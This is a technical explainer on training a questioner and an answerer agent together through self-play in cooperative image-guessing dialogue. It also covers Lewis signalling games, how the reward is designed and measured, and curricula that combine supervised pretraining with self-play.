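# Training a questioner and an answerer together: self-play reinforcement learning in cooperative dialogue, and whether the language stays useful to humans

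## The cooperative question game and the ideas behind it

Cooperative dialogue training teaches machine-learning systems, called agents, to converse by giving two of them a task that neither can finish alone. One agent, the questioner, has to identify something it cannot see. The other, the answerer, can see it and answers questions about it. Both receive the same reward, which depends on how good the questioner's guess is.

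*Learning Cooperative Visual Dialog Agents with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Das, Kottur and colleagues, 2017) builds such a game around photographs. In one example, the answerer, A-Bot, sees a picture, while the questioner, Q-Bot, has only the caption "Two zebra are walking around their pen at the zoo." Q-Bot asks whether there are any people in the picture, and A-Bot says no. Q-Bot asks about clouds, and A-Bot says it can't see the sky. Q-Bot asks whether the zebras are facing each other, and A-Bot says no. Q-Bot then has to find the picture in a lineup that may well contain other zebras. Both agents earn more reward the more the exchange improves Q-Bot's estimate of the picture.

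Q-Bot's state, the information available to it, consists of the caption and the dialogue so far. A-Bot's state also includes the photograph, which gives the agents a reason to talk. Because they share a reward, neither gains by misleading the other, and Das and colleagues point out that the pair can be treated as a single "meta-agent" whose two halves can communicate only through language. The reward does not take a human listener into account, so it is an open question whether the language stays useful to people.

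Each agent acts through a policy, the probability distribution from which it draws its next word or utterance, given its state. After the zebra caption, Q-Bot's policy might give a probability of, say, 0.2 to a question about people and 0.1 to one about the sky, with the rest spread over thousands of other questions. Training shifts these probabilities. Because the agent samples from the distribution, it sometimes tries a question that currently has a low probability, and can discover that the question leads to a high reward.

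The dialogues for this training come from self-play. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, define self-play as agents' interaction with copies or past versions of themselves. Das and colleagues were inspired by AlphaGo, the Go program that learned first from the games of human experts and then from games against itself. The term "self-play" fits the question game a little loosely, because Q-Bot and A-Bot are separate networks with different jobs, but they still learn from dialogues that they produce with each other.

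### Lewis's signalling game

The question game has a precursor in philosophy. In *Convention* (1969), David Lewis tried to explain how language can rest on convention when people would have needed a language to agree on the first words. He started from coordination problems, in which people care much more about making their choices fit together than about which fitting combination they reach. For example, local telephone calls in Oberlin, Ohio, used to cut off after three minutes, and residents developed the habit of having the original caller ring back while the other person waited. The opposite habit would have worked almost as well, provided everyone had it.

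In a signalling game, a sender and a receiver try to coordinate through signals. The world is in one of N states, and only the sender knows which. The sender picks one of N signals, and the receiver sees it and picks one of N actions. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Lewis Signaling Games* describes the standard version, in which each state has exactly one right action and both players get a payoff of one if the receiver takes it and zero otherwise.

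Lewis's own example, as retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), has three states. A sexton in a church tower can see whether the redcoats (British troops) are staying home, coming by land or coming by sea. The sexton hangs zero, one or two lanterns in the belfry, and Paul Revere, watching from below, goes home or rides out with the matching warning. The table shows three of the codes the sexton might use.

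| What the sexton sees | What Revere should do | Code A | Code B | Code C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redcoats stay home | Go home | 0 lanterns | 2 lanterns | 1 lantern |
| Redcoats come by land | Warn of an attack by land | 1 lantern | 1 lantern | 2 lanterns |
| Redcoats come by sea | Warn of an attack by sea | 2 lanterns | 0 lanterns | 0 lanterns |
| **States handled correctly if Revere reads by the same code** | | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
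| **States handled correctly if Revere reads by code A** | | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

There are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways to pair three signals with three states one to one, and N! ways to pair N signals with N states. All of them are equally good because the payoff depends only on what Revere does, so if both men swap the meanings of two signals, no outcome changes. A signal also doesn't have to resemble its meaning. According to the notes to a teaching model of this game in NetLogo, a simulation program, nothing boat-shaped is necessary to announce troops arriving by boat. But if the sexton and Revere each picked one of the six codes at random, they would succeed a third of the time on average, which is no better than if Revere guessed without a signal.

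Some stable codes are worse than these six. Suppose the sexton hangs one lantern whether the attack is by land or by sea, while Revere takes one lantern to mean land and anything else to mean "go home". If the states are equally likely, they succeed two times in three. Neither man can improve the code alone, because no signal would make Revere warn of an attack by sea, and Revere can't tell from one lantern which attack is coming. Game theorists call this partial pooling. In the laboratory experiments reported in *David Lewis in the Lab* (Bruner, O'Connor and colleagues, 2015), small groups quickly developed signal meanings without explicit agreement, but less reliably when there were more than two states or when some states were more likely than others.

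Researchers still use Lewis's game, now with language models as players. In *From Signals to Structure*, Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) had two models invent a code for eight objects that differed in colour, shape and size. In all three runs where each agent kept a private notebook, at least one position in the message came to stand for a single feature, but the pairing of positions with features changed from run to run. The codes were imperfect, with the agents correct about 65 percent of the time in the last fifty rounds, against 25 percent by chance, so this is a rough illustration of the arbitrariness in Lewis's table.

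Because self-play conventions can be arbitrary, agents from separate training runs may fail to coordinate. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives the example of robots that learn by self-play to avoid each other. Some training runs settle on swerving left and others on swerving right, so robots from separate runs crash half the time. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), Hu, Lerer and colleagues make the more general point that self-play can produce highly specialised conventions that fail with partners who were absent from training. A person talking to A-Bot was also absent from its training, so its conventions may fail with them too.

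Emergent communication is a signalling system that agents develop because a shared reward requires it, rather than by copying human text. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) write in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* that the symbols start with no meaning or rules of use and acquire both through play. In 2016 and 2017, researchers began to study this with deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks learn from reward. The strictest set-ups keep the agents' internal workings separate. In the experiments of Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, only the symbols and feedback on whether an exchange succeeded pass between agents.

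A symbol is grounded when it has a stable link to something in the world, such as a colour. *Lexical Consensus* (2026) sets a stricter standard, in which the link must also work in both directions and be shared by the whole group. Every agent that sees red produces the word, and every agent that receives the word picks out red. Reward alone does not guarantee this. In *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025), the sender and receiver are in separate environments and share almost nothing except the signal and the reward, yet they can learn to coordinate while interpreting the signals differently.

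### What questions add

In Lewis's game, the receiver waits for a signal and acts on it. Q-Bot is also a receiver, but it asks questions over several rounds. In a referential game, messages serve to pick out an object. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (Brandizzi, 2023) calls such a game "multi-step" if the receiver can ask for more information before choosing.

Good questions reduce how much the answerer has to say, because they direct each answer to the part of the hidden information that matters. Twenty yes-or-no answers can separate 2²⁰, or about a million, possibilities. As a first check, Das and colleagues used a toy world of 64 objects, each with a shape, a colour and a style, and four options for each attribute. If A-Bot has four symbols and two turns, it can send only 16 different messages, too few to identify the object. But Q-Bot needs just two of the three attributes,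 and two attributes have only 16 combinations. So the agents can succeed every time, as long as Q-Bot's questions tell A-Bot which attributes to report.

Questions also multiply the arbitrary choices. The symbol "1" can mean purple after a question about colour and something else after a question about shape. With three question symbols for the three attributes, and four answer symbols for the options of each, there are 3! × (4!)³ = 82,944 possible codes that all earn the same reward. Training has to get both agents to use the same one. The agents also have to keep track of what they have asked and answered, which Lewis's single exchange didn't require.

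### From recorded dialogues to interaction

The existing way to build an agent like A-Bot was to train it to copy people. For VisDial, a collection of human conversations about images, researchers paired workers on the online job marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk, one to ask and one to answer, and trained networks to reproduce the answers. In each round, the network receives the image, the human dialogue so far and the next human question, and has to generate the human's reply. Das and colleagues object that the procedure then discards the network's answer and starts the next round from a record containing the human's answer instead.

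Suppose the network wrongly answers that there are people in the zebra picture. A live questioner might ask what they are wearing. The recorded questioner was told that there are none and asks about the clouds next, so the network's mistake has no effect on the rest of the conversation. The network can't steer the conversation either, because the data contains no correct answers for a dialogue that takes a new direction. Das and colleagues add that even thousands of human dialogues are a very sparse sample of what one could ask about images.

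The better argument against relying on recorded dialogue alone is that mistakes build up. Lazaridou and Baroni make a broader but less convincing one, that an agent cannot, by definition, learn to interact from passive exposure to data, even records of interactions. As stated, this is too strong. A network that has learned to predict human replies can often give passable replies to a live partner, and Das and colleagues start their agents on recorded dialogue before switching to self-play.

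Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, give this a mathematical form. Let J be the total reward that a policy can expect over a dialogue of H turns, π the learned policy and π′ the policy behind the recorded dialogues. Let εᵢ measure how far the two policies differ at turn i, counting from zero, and let R be the largest reward possible in one turn. Then

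|J(π) − J(π′)| ≤ R · Σᵢ (H − i) · εᵢ

A deviation at turn i is weighted by H − i because it changes the history that every later turn builds on. If the deviation is the same size ε at every turn, the sum is ε · H(H + 1)/2. For ten turns that is 55ε, compared with 10ε if each error affected only its own turn. The formula gives an upper bound, and the damage in a real dialogue may be much smaller.

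Experiments by Wang and colleagues support the case for interaction, provided the simulated user behaves realistically. They trained a small language model to tutor a simulated student in mathematics. Accuracy was 85.0 percent after training on fixed dialogue histories and 89.3 percent after training in live exchanges with a simulated user, though the second figure varied by several points between runs. On a document-editing task, the same change lowered the score, which measures overlap with a target text, from 33.8 to 26.1. They blame simulated users that accept bad work too readily. After they retrained the simulator on more realistic user behaviour, tutoring accuracy rose to 91.5 percent and the editing score to 34.6. That behaviour came from a larger language model playing the user, so the results are weaker evidence about real people than the talk of human alignment suggests.

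The quality of the partner therefore limits what an agent can learn from interaction. *MIMESIS* (2026), a method for training dialogue agents, also relies on a learned simulated user, but freezes it while the agent learns. When Q-Bot and A-Bot train together, both keep changing, so neither gives the other a fixed standard of how people talk.

### Why the agents exchange words

Neural networks compute with vectors, which are lists of numbers, so the easiest way to connect two networks is to let them exchange vectors. In *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Foerster, Assael and colleagues did this with a method that sends the training signal from the receiver back through the message to the sender, so the sender learns how each number should have been different. The signal can't pass through words in this way, because a word is one item from a fixed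 list and can't be changed by a small amount. According to the survey *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), this makes agents that use discrete symbols less efficient to train.

Das and colleagues accept this drawback for two reasons. First, people can read words, so they can inspect the agents' conversations and, after training, take over either role. For example, a visually impaired person could question A-Bot about a photograph, or someone could think of an image and let Q-Bot guess it. Second, they want to prevent cheating. Q-Bot's task is to estimate a vector of features that an image-recognition network computes from the picture. If the channel carried vectors, A-Bot could ignore the question and send that very vector, giving Q-Bot a perfect score without any dialogue. Lazaridou and Baroni make the related point that the discrete bottleneck keeps the two agents separate,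 because a continuous link would work like one more layer inside a single large network.

Discrete symbols alone do not stop the cheating. In pilot runs in the toy world, Das and colleagues found that with 64 or more answer symbols, A-Bot gave each of the 64 objects its own symbol and ignored what Q-Bot asked. They got real question-and-answer exchanges only after reducing the vocabulary. English allows too many messages to prevent this kind of cheating. A vocabulary of a thousand words allows 10¹⁵ different five-word answers, more than enough to number every photograph in any lineup. To keep the agents' words close to English when working with real photographs, Das and colleagues therefore first trained them on the recorded human dialogues of VisDial.

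## The image-guessing game, its reward and its two agents

Das and colleagues run the game for ten rounds. In round t, Q-Bot produces a question qₜ, A-Bot produces an answer aₜ, and Q-Bot updates its guess about the image. When their turn to speak comes, the agents have this information, where c is the caption and I is the image:

- Q-Bot: c, q₁, a₁, …, qₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁
- A-Bot: I, c, q₁, a₁, …, qₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, qₜ

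Each agent may output any sequence of words from the same English vocabulary. The rules don't require Q-Bot's words to form a question or A-Bot's answer to be true. *The Devil is in the Details* (Testoni, Shekhar and colleagues) reports that the vocabulary in the released version of the agents has 7,826 entries, one for each word that occurs at least five times in the training data. A placeholder replaces rarer words. In one game in *Learning Cooperative Visual Dialog Agents with Deep Reinforcement Learning Supplement* (Das, Kottur and colleagues, 2017), Q-Bot asks what the writing on an aeroplane says and A-Bot answers with the placeholder. A person who saw the same picture had written that it said "lufthansa".

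After round t, Q-Bot guesses a list of 4,096 numbers, written ŷₜ, as an estimate of the photograph's feature vector y. This vector comes from VGG-16, an image-recognition network trained to name the objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. VGG-16 processes a picture in layers, each of which calculates new numbers from those of the layer before, and the last layer scores the possible names. Das and colleagues take y from the layer just before the last. The vector does not record individual pixels, but pictures with similar contents tend to have similar vectors. In principle Q-Bot could guess in another form, such as a written description or a picture, as long as the error can be measured.

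Neither agent sees the lineup of candidate images during the game, so Q-Bot can't choose questions to tell them apart. In the variant in *Dialog without Dialog Data* (2020), Q-Bot instead sees a small pool of images from the start and picks one directly.

### The reward for each round

Let dₜ be the distance between Q-Bot's guess after round t and the true vector. The first distance, d₀, belongs to the guess that Q-Bot makes from the caption alone. The reward for round t is

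rₜ = dₜ₋₁ − dₜ

and both agents receive it. It is positive if the round brought the guess closer to the true vector and negative if the round pushed it away. Suppose the distance is 10 after the caption and then 7, 8 and 5 after three rounds of dialogue.

| Round | Distance before | Distance after | Reward | Reward if distances are squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 7 | +3 | 100 − 49 = +51 |
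| 2 | 7 | 8 | −1 | 49 − 64 = −15 |
| 3 | 8 | 5 | +3 | 64 − 25 = +39 |
| **Whole game** | 10 | 5 | **+5** | **+75** |

In the sum of the rewards, every distance except the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels:

(d₀ − d₁) + (d₁ − d₂) + (d₂ − d₃) = d₀ − d₃ = 10 − 5 = 5

For a game of T rounds, the rewards form a telescoping sum equal to d₀ − d_T. The agents can't raise this total by making the guess worse in one round and repairing it in the next, because the loss cancels the gain. The total measures only the improvement during the dialogue and excludes whatever Q-Bot worked out from the caption.

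The formula leaves a loophole, because a worse first guess makes d₀ larger. A pair would therefore earn a higher total by ignoring the caption and then recovering its content through dialogue. The training method should discourage this, because the part of Q-Bot that makes the guess learns directly from its error relative to the true vector.

In their general account, Das and colleagues use Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between the two lists of numbers. They leave out the square root in the experiments with photographs, as does *Improving Generative Visual Dialog by Answering Diverse Questions* (Murahari, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up by some of the same researchers. The sum telescopes either way, but with squared distances the same progress earns more when the guess is further off, which is why rounds 1 and 3 no longer earn the same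 reward in the table.

Rewarding every round helps show which exchanges were useful. In the object-guessing game GuessWhat?!, the reward depends only on whether the final guess is right, so a good question in a lost game gets no reward. A per-round reward can still be too low for a question that helps later. In the example, the answer in round 2 may have prompted the successful question in round 3, but round 2 gets −1.

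Recent methods for training language models also base rewards on a before-and-after comparison. In *CIGPO* (2026), a model reads evidence over several turns before it answers a question. The reward for each turn before the last is the change in the log-probability of the right answer under a reference model that stays fixed during training. *A²TGPO* (2026) uses the change in the probability that the model being trained assigns to the right answer. The image game resembles *A²TGPO* because its reward depends on Q-Bot's own guesses. The same exchange can therefore earn more or less as Q-Bot's interpretation of the answers changes.

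### One round inside the networks

Both agents are hierarchical recurrent encoder-decoder networks. A recurrent network processes a sequence one item at a time and updates a list of numbers, its state, that summarizes the items so far. Das and colleagues use a kind called an LSTM (long short-term memory), which learns how much of the old state to keep and how much to overwrite at each step. An encoder condenses a sequence into a list of numbers, and a decoder turns a list of numbers into a sequence of words. The networks are hierarchical because one encoder condenses the words of a single exchange and another condenses the series of exchanges.

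Each state contains 512 numbers, and each word enters the network as a list of 200 numbers that the network has learned for it. The two agents share no parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. In one round, the following happens:

1. Q-Bot's question decoder starts from the state Sₜ₋₁, which summarises the caption and the earlier exchanges. It gives every word in the vocabulary a probability, draws one, and takes that word into account when it draws the next. It stops when it draws a marker for the end of the question. Suppose the result is "Are there any animals?"
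2. A-Bot's question encoder condenses the question into 512 numbers. Its history encoder combines these with the image's feature vector and with A-Bot's record of the previous exchange, and updates A-Bot's state.
3. A-Bot's answer decoder starts from the updated state and draws an answer word by word, such as "Yes, there are two elephants."
4. Each agent has a fact encoder, which reads the question and the answer together and condenses them into 512 numbers. A-Bot needs this record to keep track of what it has already told Q-Bot and to understand a later question about "them".
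5. Q-Bot's history encoder adds the new fact to Sₜ₋₁, which gives the new state Sₜ. The regression layer then calculates the guess ŷₜ from Sₜ. ("Regression" means predicting quantities, as opposed to choosing a category.) Each of the 4,096 numbers in the guess is a weighted sum of the 512 numbers in the state, so this single layer has about 2.1 million weights. The distance from ŷₜ to the true vector, compared with the distance from ŷₜ₋₁, gives the reward.

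Everything Q-Bot retains from the dialogue has to fit into its state, and the probabilities for the next question depend on that state alone. If an exchange barely changes the state, Q-Bot is likely to repeat its question. Murahari and colleagues found that Q-Bot's successive states became more alike as the dialogue went on, and they attribute its repetitive questions to this. Q-Bot also reads the caption only once and has to preserve its content through ten updates. Testoni and colleagues built a questioner that rereads the caption before every question, as a person could.

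A-Bot receives the photograph only as a VGG-16 feature vector, the same vector that Q-Bot has to guess. If VGG-16 loses a detail, such as the lettering on a sign, A-Bot can't report it and the detail can't affect the reward.

### What the reward measures and misses

The reward needs no human labels, because VGG-16 can compute a target vector for any photograph. Das and colleagues count a conversation as good if it leads to a good guess, whereas earlier work used hand-written criteria such as coherence and lack of repetition. People write the captions at first, but late in training Das and colleagues switch to a captioning program, so the agents can then play an unlimited number of games without human help.

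The words affect the reward only by changing Q-Bot's guess. A false or meaningless answer earns the same reward as a true one if Q-Bot has learned to draw the same conclusion from it.

Closeness in VGG-16's features has some connection with human perception. *Explaining Human Comparisons using Alignment-Importance Heatmaps* (2024) describes the network as a common choice for predicting how similar people will judge two images to be. That study compares human judgements with all the features in the layer Das and colleagues use, and also with selected subsets of them. The reward always adds up the differences in all 4,096 numbers by the same rule, whether or not people would notice what a particular number responds to.

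How similar two pictures seem to people also depends on what other pictures they see. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) uses 4.7 million judgements in which people saw three images and picked the odd one out. It defines the similarity of two images as the probability that people group them together, across many different third images. People easily group a picture of zebras facing each other with one of zebras standing apart if the third picture shows a kitchen. If all three pictures show zebras, people may choose the odd one out by how the animals are standing. The distance between the feature vectors of two pictures does not change with the third picture. A reward based on human judgements could capture more of this effect, but even those 4.7 million judgements cover only 1,854 images.

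One can also define an informative question by how well it separates the remaining candidates. Lee, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Large-Scale Answerer in Questioner's Mind for Visual Dialog Question Generation*, choose the question with the highest expected information gain:

gain = Σ_c Σ_a p(c) · p(a | c) · log [p(a | c) / p(a)]

Here p(c) is the current probability that c is the hidden image, p(a | c) is the probability of answer a if c is the hidden image, and p(a) is that probability averaged over all candidates. Suppose eight pictures are equally likely and the question has a definite yes or no answer for each. If the answer is yes for four pictures and no for the other four, it gives one bit of information and halves the possibilities. If the answer differs for only one picture, the expected gain is about 0.54 bits, and if it is the same for all eight, the gain is zero.

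This calculation requires a list of candidates and a model of how A-Bot would answer for each of them, and Das and colleagues' Q-Bot has neither. It also takes a lot of computation, so with nearly 10,000 images and no limit on the possible answers, Lee and colleagues have to restrict it to a small set of likely images and answers. The calculation still measures what is informative to the questioner. In one version, the model of A-Bot learns from A-Bot's own answers, so it would pick up any private meanings that A-Bot's words had acquired.

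### Percentile rank

A distance between two lists of 4,096 numbers is hard to interpret, so Das and colleagues report how well Q-Bot's guess picks out the true image from a large set. After each round, they sort all the test photographs by their distance from the guess and compute the true image's percentile rank, which is the percentage of candidate images that are further from the guess than the true image is. Random guessing would give 50 percent on average. Published scores are usually means over all the test games.

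High percentages can be misleading here. Testoni and colleagues calculate that in the test set of 9,628 images, a score of 95 percent corresponds to about place 481, and one percentage point is worth about 96 places. The place also depends on the size of the set. Testoni and Bernardi (2021) note in *The Interplay of Task Success and Dialogue Quality* that 96 percent corresponds to place 80 in a set of 2,000 images. Among 9,628 images, it would be about place 385.

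Percentile rank and reward can move in opposite directions because the reward ignores the other candidates. Suppose each feature vector had only one number, and the true image was at 0 and another zebra photograph at 9. If Q-Bot's guess moves from −10 to 7, its distance from the true image falls from 10 to 7, so the reward is +3. But the guess is now 2 away from the other photograph, which therefore ranks above the true image.

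The mean does not show how much results vary between games. The questioner that Testoni and colleagues built averages about 95.5 percent, which suggests that the true image typically ranks around 430th. When they tested it on human dialogues, half of the true images ranked in the top 100, but 126 ranked worse than chance. Those 126 games are 1.3 percent of the total, but each falls more than 50 points short of a perfect score, so together they lower the average by at least 0.65 points. Many involved objects that were hard to recognise or captions with mistakes or unknown words. Testoni and colleagues consider the measure too coarse for comparing models.

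Percentile rank also includes what Q-Bot inferred from the caption, whereas the total reward subtracts it. A high score after round ten is therefore weak evidence of communication unless the score from the caption alone was much lower. *Examining Cooperation in Visual Dialog Models* (Mironenco, Kianfar and colleagues, 2017) tested a pair of agents that had learned only from human dialogues. Replacing every word of A-Bot's answers with a random one lowered the mean percentile rank after ten rounds only from 92.6 to 91.7 percent.

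## Supervised pretraining and the switch to self-play

VisDial, the dataset introduced in *Visual Dialog* (Das, Kottur and colleagues, 2016), records people in nearly the same situation as Q-Bot and A-Bot. Two workers chatted live and could stop after ten questions and answers. One saw only a caption and asked questions to "imagine the scene better", while the other saw both the caption and the photograph and answered. In a pilot, the questioner saw a heavily blurred photograph instead of the caption, which led to questions such as "What is the pink patch at the bottom right?" Captions led to more natural questions. The workers didn't have to pick out the photograph at the end, so their dialogues show how people explore a hidden scene, which may not be the quickest way to identify it.

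Most of the questions have four to ten words, and the answers average 2.9 words. People tend to ask first about the things in the caption, then about their details, the setting and the weather. Because they can't see the picture, they often ask questions that can't be answered from it, and answers often begin with "I can't tell" or "I can't see".

For the image-guessing game, Das and colleagues used VisDial v0.5, an early version of the dataset with a dialogue of ten question-answer pairs for each of 68,000 photographs. According to *Recursive Visual Attention in Visual Dialog* (2018), version 0.9 covers about 123,000 photographs and version 1.0 adds 10,000, so later scores may come from models trained on much more human data.

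### Learning to predict the next line

In supervised pretraining, each agent learns to predict what the human in its role said next. The method is called maximum likelihood because it adjusts the network's parameters to make the recorded words as probable as possible. For one dialogue, the quantities to minimise are

L_Q = − Σₜ log π_Q(qₜ | c, q₁, a₁, …, qₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

L_A = − Σₜ log π_A(aₜ | I, c, q₁, a₁, …, qₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, qₜ)

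where every q and a comes from the human record and t runs from 1 to 10. The log-probability of a sentence is the sum of the log-probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. Suppose the human answered "two people", and A-Bot gives a probability of 0.5 to "two", 0.1 to "people" after "two", and 0.8 to stopping there. The whole answer has a probability of 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.04 and adds −ln 0.04 ≈ 3.2 to the loss. If training raises the probability of "people" to 0.4, the answer adds only about 1.8. Meanwhile, the part of Q-Bot that guesses the image learns to bring its guess closer to the true feature vector.

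The questioner and answerer do not interact during supervised pretraining. Each network trains on recorded dialogue, so it never has to cope with its own mistakes. This is true even within a sentence, because the network predicts each word from the human's previous words. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) call this problem exposure bias in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*.

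### Why reward can't do the job alone

With VisDial's vocabulary of 7,826 words, there are about 3 × 10¹⁹ possible five-word questions, and hardly any of them make sense. Random exchanges in the image game sometimes earn a positive reward, because any string of words changes Q-Bot's state and therefore its guess. But if A-Bot's words are unrelated to the photograph, the reward depends on luck and the bots can learn almost nothing from it.

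Ranzato and colleagues tried to train networks for summarising, translating and captioning with reinforcement learning from random weights, but the networks did not converge in a reasonable time. They explain the benefit of pretraining through perplexity, which is roughly the number of words that remain plausible at each step. Perplexity was about 50 for a good pretrained network and close to 10,000 for an untrained one. Over five words, this gives roughly 3 × 10⁸ plausible sequences for the pretrained network and 10²⁰ for the untrained one.

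Pretraining also determines which language the agents speak. Das and colleagues think it is extremely difficult for agents to discover a human-readable language from real photographs, and pointless because English already exists.

### What the supervised agents get wrong

When the two pretrained agents first talk to each other, they produce English, but the dialogue is often repetitive. In one game about a couple of people on skis, Q-Bot asks "Are they wearing goggles?" five times in ten rounds and gets "Yes" each time. In another, about a skateboarder, it asks five times in a row what colour his shoes are. Das and colleagues suspect that one error leads to more. That fits the training data, because people rarely repeat a question that has just been answered, so Q-Bot has had little practice in continuing after a repetition. The pair's guesses improve for the first two or three rounds and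 then get worse.

A-Bot's answers are often vague. In the skiing game, it says that it can't tell whether the people are male or female, what they are wearing or what colour the skis are. Das and colleagues explain that human answers vary a lot, which makes a noncommittal answer a safe choice under maximum likelihood. Suppose A-Bot can't identify a colour well and has learned to give "I can't tell" a probability of 20 percent and each of eight colours 10 percent. "I can't tell" is then the most probable single answer, even though people name a colour in 80 percent of such cases. The game gives little reward for that answer because it hardly improves Q-Bot's guess.

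### The switch, one round at a time

Das and colleagues first pretrain the agents for 15 epochs, or passes through the training data. They then introduce self-play gradually, starting with the last round of each 10-round dialogue. For the first K rounds, the agents continue supervised training on the human dialogue. In the remaining 10 − K rounds, they produce the questions and answers themselves and learn through policy gradients. These make exchanges that earned a positive reward more probable and those that earned a negative reward less probable. K starts at 9 and falls by one per epoch until it reaches 0.

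| Epoch | K | Rounds with supervised training | Rounds with self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–15 | – | 1–10 | none |
| 16 | 9 | 1–9 | 10 |
| 17 | 8 | 1–8 | 9–10 |
| 18–23 | 7 to 2 | 1–7, shrinking to 1–2 | 8–10, growing to 3–10 |
| 24 | 1 | 1 | 2–10 |
| 25 | 0 | none | 1–10 |

In epoch 16, Q-Bot therefore asks only one question of its own, after nine rounds of human dialogue, so a nonsensical question affects only one round. In epoch 17, the history also includes one exchange between Q-Bot and A-Bot, and each later epoch adds another. By the time the bots play all ten rounds, they have practiced with histories that are mostly their own.

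An abrupt switch would go straight from supervising all ten rounds (K = 10) to supervising none (K = 0). One strange question in round 1 could disrupt the nine rounds after it, and the rewards would mostly reflect differences between bad continuations. Das and colleagues say that the gradual schedule keeps the team from suddenly diverging after a single incorrect question or answer. They call the schedule crucial, but none of the variants in their main comparison leaves it out, so they don't show how much it contributes.

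Better evidence for a gradual switch comes from Ranzato and colleagues, who had earlier used the same idea within single sentences. After pretraining, their method used reward for only the last two or three words of a sentence and supervision for the rest, then extended the reward step by step towards the beginning. They found this schedule important in all three of their tasks. Compared with supervised training alone, the method raised BLEU, which measures overlap with human text, from 17.7 to 20.7 for translation and from 27.8 to 29.2 for captioning. However, their reward was also BLEU, so training continued to reward human wording, whereas nothing in the image game does so once K reaches 0.

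### Which should come first?

Agents can also invent a language through self-play first and learn English afterwards. Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020) compared the two orders in *On the Interaction between Supervision and Self-Play in Emergent Communication*. They wanted to use as few human examples as possible, and tested whether a listener trained in each order could understand a speaker of the intended language on new inputs.

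They used two games, each with a single message and no questions. In the first, the speaker describes an object with six properties, such as colour and shape. Each property can take ten values, so there are a million possible objects. The listener has to reconstruct all six properties from a six-word message. The intended language is artificial and has 60 words, one for each value. In the second game, the speaker describes a photograph in up to 15 words and the listener picks it from a set of ten. The intended language is English, taken from human captions but limited to a vocabulary of 100 words.

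Lowe and colleagues got the best results in both games when they used all the human examples before any self-play. They judged results in the object game by the number of examples needed to reach 95 percent accuracy, and in the photograph game by accuracy with a fixed 10,000 examples.

Agents have difficulty inventing a language from scratch. If the speaker's messages are random, the listener does best to ignore them, and if the listener ignores them, the speaker has no reason to change them. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium. A few human examples can help the agents avoid it by giving them a usable code to start from.

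The second reason is that the languages agents invent usually differ from the intended one, so inventing one teaches them little that is useful later. Even with supervision first, agents in the object game needed at least 17 examples before adding self-play beat supervised learning alone. In the photograph game, Lowe and colleagues trained 50 pairs of agents, then trained a single listener to imitate the 50 listeners. This listener understood English much better if the pairs had started with 10,000 captions than with 1,000, although it did well with speakers from its own population in both cases.

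The third reason would apply even if self-play produced languages with the right structure. Lowe and colleagues demonstrate it with one property, ten values and ten words. Agents that start with self-play find a code that works. When they then learn the correct meanings of some words, the other words keep their old meanings. Suppose self-play settles on word 1 for red, word 2 for blue and word 3 for green, and the agents then learn from a human example that word 1 means blue. Now words 1 and 2 both mean blue, and no word means red. If the agents instead learn that word 1 means blue before self-play, they have to find different meanings for words 2 and 3 during self-play, since using blue again would reduce their reward.

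Self-play can only partly fill such gaps, because several codes may still be equally good, as in Lewis's game. Ten words have 10! = 3,628,800 possible one-to-one codes. Four correct examples reduce these to 6! = 720, and it takes nine to leave only one. So the agents may make sensible but incorrect choices for the untaught words.

To test the third reason on the full object game, Lowe and colleagues replaced the invented languages with 50 artificial ones that had the same structure as the intended language but with the words and their order shuffled. A listener trained on all 50 and then on human-style examples still needed three times as many examples as one trained on agents that had started with supervision. In principle, the listener trained on the 50 languages could have worked out that each value has its own word, but ordinary supervised training doesn't lead to such inferences. Lowe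 and colleagues calculate that 14 well-chosen examples would be enough for a learner that knew this rule. Nine examples with no values in common cover 54 of the 60 words, and five more settle which word goes with which property.

"Supervision first" does not mean that a clean break is best, though. Lowe and colleagues also compared several schedules:

| Schedule | What happens |
|---|---|
| Self-play, then supervision | Self-play until performance levels off, then human examples |
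| Supervision, then self-play | The same in the opposite order |
| Random mixture | Each step uses human examples with a fixed probability, and self-play otherwise |
| Alternation | Supervision first, then blocks of self-play alternating with blocks of supervision |
| Alternation with a frozen speaker | The speaker stops learning after the first supervised stage |
| Alternation with random freezing | The speaker stops learning only at randomly chosen times |

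In the photograph game, supervision followed by only self-play did much worse than schedules that returned to human examples. A block of self-play usually lowered the listener's accuracy with English, and the next block of supervision raised it above its earlier level. Freezing the speaker helped slightly. The other schedules differed little, and Lowe and colleagues doubt that the ranking would hold elsewhere.

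This suggests a risk for the image-guessing game, whose curriculum ends with no supervision. The evidence is indirect, because Lowe and colleagues' agents exchange only one message and can't derail a conversation. Gupta, Lanctot and Lazaridou (2021) later took alternation further in *Dynamic population-based meta-learning for multi-agent communication with natural language*. They begin with supervised training on 5,000 human examples and return to these examples in every training cycle to keep the language from drifting.

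### Learning from a handful of examples

Lovering and Pavlick (2020), in *Self-play for Data Efficient Language Acquisition*, study how much self-play can add to a very small amount of teaching. Their agent must learn both to speak and to listen, but it interacts with its teacher, a program with a fixed vocabulary, in only one of these roles. Between lessons, the agent plays both roles itself. It describes an item, tries to pick that item from a set of five using its own description, and gets a reward if it succeeds.

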